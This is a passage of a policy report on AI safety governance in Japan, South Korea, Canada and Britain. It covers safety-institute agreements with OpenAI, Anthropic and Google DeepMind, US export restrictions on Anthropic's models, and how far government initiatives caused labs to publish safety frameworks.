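So far the lawsuits have led to disclosure, but no change in OpenAI's practices can be traced to them. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the attacker's chats sealed, allowing only narrow redactions, mainly of operational advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province had opposed it (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The unsealed complaints were due to become public on 8 December and should give Canadian ministers a fuller view of the conversations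 than OpenAI is known to have given them since February.

OpenAI also wants the cases heard in British Columbia instead of California. Corley scheduled a hearing on that request for 17 December.

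## Japan's AI law and the agreements of the Japanese and Korean safety institutes

Unlike Canada, Japan has an AI law, but the law does not require labs to test models, publish safety documents or report incidents. The government can study harm caused by AI and give advice. In January 2026 it asked the social network X to curb sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, and X had not replied when a minister announced the request. Between October 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made five agreements to work with the Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes. None of the published terms gives either institute access to a model before release.

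### What Japan's law asks of companies

The law's main purpose is to increase the development and use of AI in Japan. Under Article 7 in the government's English translation (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025), businesses that build, sell or use AI should use it to become more efficient and create new industries. They must also cooperate with government measures, while universities and research bodies need only "endeavor to cooperate".

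The law's definition of AI covers any technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference or judgement. A frontier lab has the same duty as a shop that runs a chatbot, because nothing in the law depends on a model's abilities or the computation used to train it.

Two articles deal with risk. Under Article 13 the government writes guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16 it collects information on AI trends, analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and gives guidance or advice to those involved. The Japan AI Safety Institute plans to provide technical help with these inquiries, and its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) gives deepfakes and copyright infringement as examples. The government could also use Article 16 to gather information about a model that might help someone build a weapon, but it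 could not make the lab hand over documents, let inspectors in or delay the release. The prime minister's AI headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet, can only "ask for necessary cooperation" from a private company.

The law gives no reason for its lack of fines, but its aims suggest that legislators did not want to drive developers away. Article 3 calls for stronger Japanese AI industries and for keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan. Other Japanese laws already cover the main dangers that the article lists, which are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The government must review the law and act on the results if necessary, so it could propose penalties later, but the review has no deadline.

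### The request about Grok

In January 2026 people were using Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. Japan's Cabinet Office, which oversees the AI law, asked X Corp, the company behind the social network X, to make immediate improvements. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that the company had not responded. She said the government would examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if nothing changed, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, reported that the government might issue guidance, the formal tool available under the AI law. It had not yet done so, and it is unclear whether it ever did. Any penalty would have had to come from a different law.

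xAI did change Grok. Late on 14 January it announced that it had stopped users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). That was two days before Onoda made Japan's request public, and Japan was far from the only government complaining. Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok, which would have worried the company more than a request from Tokyo. Japan may have added a little to the pressure, but there is no good reason to credit it with the change.

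A month later Canada, which had no AI law, got a written answer from OpenAI within two days of meeting its executives. The companies and cases were very different, but the comparison suggests that a duty to cooperate has little effect unless there is a penalty for breaking it, and that a public dispute can work even when no penalty is available.

### What the agreements give the institutes

The American institute's agreements of August 2024 gave it access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. The published terms of the Japanese and Korean agreements are much weaker.

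| Date | Signed by | Terms on safety | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Anthropic and the Japanese institute | Exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate their models | None mentioned; exchange of information |
| 27 April 2026 | Google DeepMind and South Korea's science ministry | Work with the Korean institute on research and best practices | None mentioned; research and exchange of information |
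| 29 May 2026 | OpenAI and the Japanese institute | Exchange views on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity | None mentioned; exchange of information |
| 16 June 2026 | OpenAI and the Korean institute | Share evaluation methods for high-risk fields and technical information for tests in Korean | None mentioned; exchange of information |
| 17 June 2026 | Anthropic and South Korea's science ministry | Cooperate with the Korean institute on safety evaluations of models and AI agents | Implied, but not whether before or after release |

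The Japanese institute's announcements, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) and *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), summarise the agreements in a few lines each. The OpenAI agreement is looser because the two sides agreed only to exchange views and explore "opportunities for cooperation".

Anthropic's agreement with Australia, which includes joint safety and security evaluations, shows that a lab will sometimes offer more. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) likens it to Anthropic's arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The comparison with Japan is doubtful, because the Japanese summary does not mention joint model evaluations.

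South Korea appears to have received less from OpenAI than it asked for. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* reported that the science ministry proposed in May 2026 that the Korean institute and OpenAI cooperate on safety assessments and joint research, and that OpenAI agreed to consider it. DigitalToday reported that in the agreement that followed, the two sides promised to share methods and benchmarks but left specific tasks and a schedule for later talks. Those tasks may still include assessments of OpenAI's models.

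The Korean agreement with Anthropic comes closest to actual testing. According to DigitalToday's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026), it covers safety evaluations of models and attacks on autonomous agents to find their weaknesses. This work requires access to the models, but possibly only to the versions that any customer can buy. Anthropic described the work more narrowly, as evaluating the safety of its models in Korean. That would still be useful, because a Korean institute is better placed than a lab in San Francisco to notice when a safeguard fails in Korean.

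Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) is mostly about science and training, with one sentence on the Korean safety institute. The company presented its cooperation with the institute as following from its Seoul commitments. However, it had not promised in Seoul to work with any particular institute, and the partnership came 23 months later.

The verdict on all five agreements is "cannot be checked" because outsiders can't see whether the organisations are exchanging information, and the published terms include no deadlines or promises to publish results.

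### The joint tests of the international network

The Japanese and Korean institutes also belong to a network of national institutes that run tests together. The network first met in November 2024 and had ten members by July 2025. By February 2026 it had met five times and completed at least three joint exercises.

The second exercise, in February 2025, was about evaluating language models in different languages. The members released the reports on it and the third exercise at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The title of the second report begins with "Improving Methodologies", which describes its purpose well. A model might refuse dangerous questions less often when one institute asks them in Japanese than when another asks them in English. The safeguards may be weaker in Japanese, the translation may have made the questions sound more innocent, or the institutes may have judged the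 answers differently. Institutes have to work out the reason before anyone can rely on their results, but this is groundwork and not a check on a lab's next release.

The Japanese institute says the exercises spread evaluation methods and knowledge among the members. It does not mention any company changing a model as a result.

The network has also moved away from the word "safety". After Britain and the United States renamed their own institutes, some members blocked a proposal in July 2025 to rename the network, according to *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). In December the members agreed on a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Two months later they published a list of points they agreed on about evaluation. One was that an evaluation should have a clear purpose, which suggests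 that this work is still at an early stage.

The Japanese and South Korean institutes have also begun to work together directly. They held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. About 30 people attended, and the Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and on attacking systems that handle both images and text.

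### The American restrictions of 2026

In May 2026, South Korea's science ministry met Anthropic and asked it to share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026). The ministry was also seeking entry to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's group of partners with access to its Mythos models. Choi Hye-rim (2026) reported in *미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄…정부 "파악 중"* that the government and some Korean companies had joined by 12 June, when the US export order cut them off.

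The ministry signed its agreement with Anthropic five days after the order. The agreement gave the Korean institute a partner for evaluating models, but at the time Anthropic could not lawfully give Koreans access to its two newest models.

The United States lifted the order on 30 June, but Ahn Se-jun reported the next day that the Korean government and companies had heard nothing beyond Anthropic's public notice about when their access would resume. NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* described the status of all foreign Mythos 5 users as still undefined. South Korea still had no access to Mythos in late October. It is unclear whether any Japanese body had access to Mythos before the order or has obtained it since.

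In July, national institutes met in Seoul. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads the Korean institute, said afterwards that the American restrictions had unsettled them, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). Delegates wanted the US government to share relevant information earlier, before it took similar action again. Kim also described a growing concern that tighter American and Chinese controls would put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage. If this one official's account is accurate, the delegates made a modest request for warning, and apparently did not ask for an exemption that would let them keep testing.

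South Korea's government concluded instead that it should depend less on foreign models. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reported that fears about access had sped up the government's plans for its own cybersecurity model. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reported calls for the country to use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage. South Korea has more to bargain with than Britain, since AI data centres need its memory chips. But withholding chips would also hurt the Korean companies that sell them, and would be a drastic way to get a small research institute a model to test.

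The White House reportedly relented in October, but the change seems to have helped only Britain. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described the result as "preferential access" for Britain's AISI.

### Has any other institute tested an unreleased model?

Apart from the American centre, AISI appears to be the only national institute that has tested a frontier model before its release. The evidence that others have not is strongest for Japan, whose institute was still planning in March 2026 to build the facilities it needs to evaluate frontier models for misuse. It had about 30 staff, some of them part-time, compared with about 200 at AISI, by AISI's own count. The Japanese government plans to double its institute's staff, which would still be less than a third of AISI's.

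The Japanese institute also reported two problems that could discourage labs from working with it. It struggles to recruit specialists on civil service terms, and its staff work under several organisations' rules for handling information. A lab worried about leaks would want a single set of rules before giving the institute access to an unreleased model.

The case is less clear for South Korea, because its agreement with Anthropic would allow tests before release. But the agreement is recent, and four months after signing it the government still did not have Anthropic's strongest models. In an interview with Kim Dong-won on 19 November, shortly before the Korean institute's second anniversary, its head stressed that the response to AI risks should be one ordinary people would notice, and should include somewhere to take new concerns. That is a reasonable priority for a public body, but quite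 different from AISI's. The Canadian institute asked to see OpenAI's internal procedures, not an unreleased model, and the EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 only after its release.

A lab could have given another institute early access without announcing it, just as AISI's early access to Gemini Ultra went unannounced for a time. But the Japanese and Korean governments publicised agreements that only covered sharing methods, so they would probably have announced a test of an unreleased model.

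It may not matter much that only one institute outside the United States does this work. Much of what Japan and South Korea could add, such as tests in their own languages, is still useful after release, because a lab can repair a weak safeguard then. Testing whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks is more urgent, but a second institute would partly repeat AISI's work, and every extra tester is another place from which a model without safeguards could escape. The drawback of relying on one institute became clear in September 2026, when AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1 and no other foreign institute had the model to test.

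## How much of the labs' behaviour these governments caused

Britain, South Korea, Japan and Canada deserve the most credit for things they set up or requested by name, such as AISI's tests. They deserve the least for the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which those companies had written or begun to plan before the Seoul summit. Credit is hardest to assign for the frameworks that other companies published around the February 2025 deadline. The Seoul commitments probably explain their timing, but European and Californian rules would have pushed several of these companies towards something similar within a year.

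### Why cause is hard to establish

All five frontier labs signed the Seoul commitments, so there is no control group among them. The closest substitute is DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers that never signed. Neither had published a safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, but neither had Mistral or Z.ai, which did sign.

Of the 16 companies that made commitments to the White House, ten also signed the Seoul text, and eight of those ten published a framework. The other six (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) did not sign, and none of them is on METR's list of companies with a framework. None of the six competes to build the most capable models, which probably explains why they neither signed nor published a framework. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that signing led companies to publish.

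Several governments also wanted companies to adopt safety frameworks at the same time. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, a paper from January 2025, describes three overlapping efforts. The Seoul deadline was a few weeks away, the EU was drafting a code under which developers would adopt a framework for systemic risks, and 17 Chinese companies had just promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines". An American company that published a framework that February may have been keeping its Seoul promise, preparing for the EU code, or both.

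The labs' part in writing the governments' requests makes it even harder to tell how much those requests changed. Britain's 2023 guidance on capability scaling probably drew on work by ARC Evals and Anthropic, and AI developers helped to shape both the Hiroshima questionnaire and the Canadian code. If a company helps to write a request, its later behaviour will tend to match the request even if the request changed nothing. The companies own the documents that could settle the question, such as drafts and board papers from the months before each summit.

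### Five tests

Five questions can still narrow the answer:

- Did the change follow the initiative? A cause has to come first, though a company may act early on a pledge that it knows is coming.
- Had the company planned the change already? A draft or announcement from before the request counts against the government's claim.
- Did companies outside the initiative change too? If so, something else was probably at work.
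- What other pressure was there at the time?
- What happened when the initiative weakened? If the behaviour stopped, the initiative was probably sustaining it. If it continued, the initiative may never have mattered, or it may have created a habit.

The last column of the table gives a judgement of how much the government influenced the company. "Large" means that the company would probably not have acted without the government, "moderate" that the government probably changed when or how it acted, and "small" that the government encouraged it slightly at most. These grades are separate from the verdicts on promises.

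| Case | Followed the initiative? | Planned already? | Companies outside it | Other pressure | When the initiative weakened | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023 to May 2024 | All came before Seoul; the last two came after Britain's 2023 request | Yes at Anthropic and OpenAI; Google DeepMind was exploring a scheme | Magic published in mid-2024, before signing | Evaluators' proposals, White House commitments, each other | Frameworks survived, with weaker pledges to pause | Small |
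| Frameworks around the February 2025 deadline | Yes, six in eight days | No public sign of it at most companies | DeepSeek and Alibaba have none; the Shanghai AI Laboratory published one without signing | EU draft code | No signatory's first framework after March 2025 | Moderate to large |
| British access to unreleased models | Yes | No, though OpenAI already used private testers | No known access to models from Meta or xAI | American agreements from August 2024 | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 | Large |
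| Safeguards repaired after AISI's reports, 2025 | Yes | Labs already tested their own safeguards | Unknown | American testers | Unknown | Moderate |
| Google's quicker model cards | Yes, after the criticism of 2025 | Google already published cards, sometimes late | Main rivals had signed too | Press, campaigners, new laws | Unknown | Small |
| Hiroshima reports | Yes | Most of the content existed | Meta and xAI filed none | Little | Nine of 25 organisations had not filed again by late 2026 | Large for the forms, small for safety practice |
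| Anthropic's representative in South Korea | Yes | No | Not applicable | None | No fines before 2027; OpenAI had not finished its notification by August | Large, with no effect on its models |
| OpenAI's promised contact point for Canadian police | Yes, within days | No sign of it | No similar promise known from Google, Meta or Anthropic | Press, likely lawsuits | No public confirmation that it exists | Large, if it exists |
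| OpenAI's looser criteria for reporting users to the police | No, by OpenAI's account | Yes | Unknown | American lawsuits | Unknown | Small |
| xAI's limits on Grok's images | Unclear; they came before Japan made its request public | Unknown | Not applicable | Restrictions in three other Asian countries | Unknown | Small |
| OpenAI's pause over Astra, August 2026 | Yes, two years after Seoul | Its own framework, older than Seoul, already had a Critical level | No comparable lab outside | The Hugging Face break-in | Unknown | Small |

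The governments had most influence over steps that required little from a lab, such as completing a form, registering a contact or opening a telephone line to the police. British testing is the exception, because a lab has to spend staff time on it in the busiest weeks before a launch and trust outsiders at AISI with a model that lacks some of its safeguards. The labs resisted parts of this at first, which makes it more likely that Britain changed what they did.

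Magic published a framework months before it joined the Seoul commitments, which is evidence against the commitments having prompted the framework. But their text was public from May 2024, so the commitments may influence even companies that have not signed them.

The evidence from after the Paris summit suggests that Seoul mattered. Nvidia was the only late adopter, and there would probably have been more if the practice had been spreading by itself.

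### The White House commitments and the study that scored them

The American commitments are the earliest rival explanation. Seven companies made them in July 2023, two months before Britain asked about safety policies, and eight more companies joined in September. The commitments explain most of the labs' replies to Britain that October better than the British request does, and they probably explain some of the later system cards. But none of the eight commitments includes risk thresholds or a plan to halt, so they do not explain the safety frameworks well.

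Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is an obvious place to look for evidence that pledges to governments change companies. The 16 companies' average score was 53.3%, which appears as 54% in the abstract of the conference version. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators.

The researchers took the wording of each indicator from the commitments. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four yes-or-no questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague commitments, since it is hard to decide how much a company must do to "protect children".

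This is a careful measure of what companies could show the public at the end of 2024. It doesn't measure cause, for several reasons.

The study has no baseline for what companies were doing before they made their commitments. The researchers used an automated search to find extra documents on what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023". That was more than six months before the first commitments, so a company could score points for things it did before signing. A company that had done everything by June 2023 would have scored as well as one that did it all after signing.

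The study also covers only companies that signed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that signatories averaged 45% in June 2023 and 53% at the end of 2024, while similar companies that never signed went from 40% to 46%. The signatories gained eight points and the others six, so the pledge could account for about two points of the 53.

Companies could earn some points without changing what they did. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they did not make models that produce either. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the American institute.

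The scores suggest that the type of company mattered more than the pledge. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

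These two patterns are nearly the same, because all six forum members are among the seven July signatories. The other signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7%, the same as four of the companies that signed in September. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early improved a company's behaviour.

The scores also don't predict very well which companies later published a safety framework. Nvidia and Cohere published one despite scoring lower than IBM, which scored 53.3% and published none. Something besides a general willingness to disclose must have separated them, but not necessarily the Seoul commitments, which IBM also signed.

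Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask for a public report about six months after a pledge, partly to show whether the pledge changed what companies did. In the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima questionnaire, companies undertake to describe what they do, but not what they changed.

### American testing agreements and orders

The American institute's access agreements of August 2024 came too late to explain AISI's tests of Gemini Ultra and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agreements may explain some of the later cooperation, because OpenAI and Anthropic might have wanted one arrangement that satisfied both governments. But they covered only those two companies at first, whereas Google DeepMind had been working with AISI since at least early 2024. Britain therefore probably deserves the credit for starting these tests, and shares the credit with the United States for making them routine.

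Events in 2026 help show how British influence compares with American influence. In June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to "a small group of trusted partners" at the White House's request and told the government who the partners were, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI said it did not want such releases to become a long-term arrangement. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had required Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its newest models. Anthropic complied, although at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration with their concerns.

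OpenAI delayed a general release at the White House's request. Britain is not known to have secured such a delay in three years of testing. The White House had not issued an order, but OpenAI had just seen the US government use its legal powers against a rival, so the request carried a threat that a British one would not.

AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 is the best test of what happens when the United States objects, although the American request may not have been the only cause. According to Kelly, British officials quoted in the Financial Times saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. If they were right, Anthropic might have kept the model in the United States even without a request.

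### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU published the final version of its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and the duties it helps companies meet began to apply that August. Signatories must define measurable tiers of systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, according to the text in METR's comparison. California's frontier law, SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

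None of these can explain the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in 2023 and early 2024, except loosely, in that companies expected some kind of regulation. The EU's code is a more plausible explanation for the frameworks of February 2025, because companies had seen drafts of it by then. But Meta, which published its framework a week before the Paris summit, refused to sign the finished code that July. A draft of the code also had companies show their frameworks to regulators, so it gave them no reason to publish one.

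From the middle of 2025, European and American laws explain the labs' behaviour better than these governments' initiatives do. xAI finished its framework in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began. The Future of Life Institute observed that all five frontier labs published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some newer documents exist to satisfy the law, including OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

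Even Anthropic's new risk reports, which the company presented as its own idea, may be partly a response to the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the reports' contents look broadly consistent with the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk that California requires and the safety reports under the EU's code. But Anthropic published a forerunner in May 2025, before either set of rules was final, so the law is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

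Companies also emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI even in their reports to the G7's Hiroshima process, according to Hersey's account of the OECD's analysis. A company that already has to meet a binding rule has good reason to describe its compliance again in a voluntary report.

Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. If so, the Seoul commitments may have helped bring about the laws that now offer another explanation for the labs' behaviour. Legislators can plausibly pass such laws more easily when they can point to 12 companies with frameworks instead of four, but the early frameworks might have been enough on their own.

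### The industry's forum, customers and investors

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six have published safety frameworks, and the forum has issued technical reports on how to implement such frameworks. The forum could easily have spread the idea among its members without help from governments.

The dates weaken this explanation. Microsoft helped found the forum but published its framework 19 months later, in the week before the Paris summit. Amazon and Meta joined in the month of the Seoul summit, so the timing of their frameworks fits either explanation. Half of the 12 companies with frameworks, including xAI, Cohere and G42, were outside the forum when it had six members. According to Wang and colleagues, the forum describes frameworks as the core of the Seoul commitments, and intended its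 reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. The forum seems to have helped its members meet the deadline more than it acted as a separate cause of the frameworks.

The labs probably publish some information because buyers want to know what a product can do. Every company in the White House study reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Market pressure seems less effective at getting labs to publish the information that matters most to regulators, since even OpenAI, the top scorer, lost points for not reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses.

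Business customers might also want to see a safety framework before signing a contract, but they sign contracts all year round, so their demands would not lead six companies to publish within eight days. There is hardly any public evidence about investors. They have reason to fear a scandal or a lawsuit, but also falling behind, and Anthropic's argument against pausing on its own suggests that commercial pressure often works against caution.

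### Did the summits record intentions or change them?

Evidence from the leading labs gives some support to the view that the summits mostly recorded existing intentions. Three of the five frontier labs had frameworks before the Seoul commitments, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes as drawing inspiration from those documents. The eight best practices that companies affirmed at Seoul repeated the White House list. A week after the summit, AWSInsider (2024) quoted Amazon as saying that the commitments "in many ways represent the culmination of a multi-year effort".

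The labs' later conduct supports this view. Halting work was the Seoul promise most likely to cost a company money, and four of the five frontier labs have since weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The reactions of the British and South Korean governments were evidently not the main consideration.

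The opposing view is that a summit has the most effect on companies that are not already leading. Before the Seoul commitments, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had all told Britain about their safety work, but none had a scaling policy of its own. In 2023, Meta pointed to a decade of research on safer systems and to its responsible AI team. When it published a framework, Meta (2025) presented it as "in line with the commitment we made" at Seoul. Amazon opened its framework by calling it consistent with its endorsement of the "Korea Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Amazon had described the commitments as the end of a long effort, but it did not publish its framework until the day the Paris summit began.

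Defenders of the summits can also point to AISI. It would not exist without a decision by the British government, and it can draw on knowledge of attackers that private evaluators lack. The commitments also gave outsiders a text to cite. PauseAI's letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the Seoul wording, and Google confirmed AISI's involvement on the day the letter came out.

The two views are compatible because they are mostly about different companies. They differ on how long the later adopters would otherwise have waited. California's law would have required the largest American developers to publish a framework by January 2026, so the Seoul deadline may have brought publication forward by about eleven months for Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. California's law may never reach G42, Cohere and Naver, so without the Seoul deadline they could have published no framework at all.

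Some of the frameworks produced for the Seoul deadline had little value. Cohere's has no capability thresholds, and xAI later removed the thresholds in its draft. Among the frontier labs, the deadline's most durable result is probably Meta's framework. That is a modest achievement, but Meta was one of the labs that most needed a framework because it developed open-weight models.

### What companies and officials say

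Almost everyone who has commented on what caused the labs' behaviour has a reason to favour one answer. Anthropic credits its own policy for the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which it says followed "within a few months". OpenAI's came three months later, but Google DeepMind's took eight, and in the meantime Britain had asked both companies for their policies. Williams and Freund give Anthropic's account some independent support, writing that many companies modelled their frameworks on its policy. But a company could have done that and still published because of a government deadline.

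Statements such as Meta's and Amazon's are also weak evidence. Mentioning a summit in a document is easy and pleases the hosts, and "in line with" does not mean "because of". An admission that a company would not have published without the commitments would be far more convincing, but no lab seems to have made one. The closest is in Canada, where OpenAI's Ann O'Leary attributed the police contact point to a request from ministers.

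People who work on AI policy in middle powers are often pessimistic in private. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026, where journalists could quote speakers but not name them. One adviser said that if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser thought middle powers would need to act as a coalition, partly because Canada lacked the right chips to make such a demand alone.

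Another speaker, who had recently visited California, reported that some people working on frontier models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were very worried about the pace of development. The speaker said these staff wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith. This is an advocate's account of private conversations, so it may not be reliable. If it is accurate, some of the labs' staff think pressure from these governments could help, which is more than their employers have said in public.
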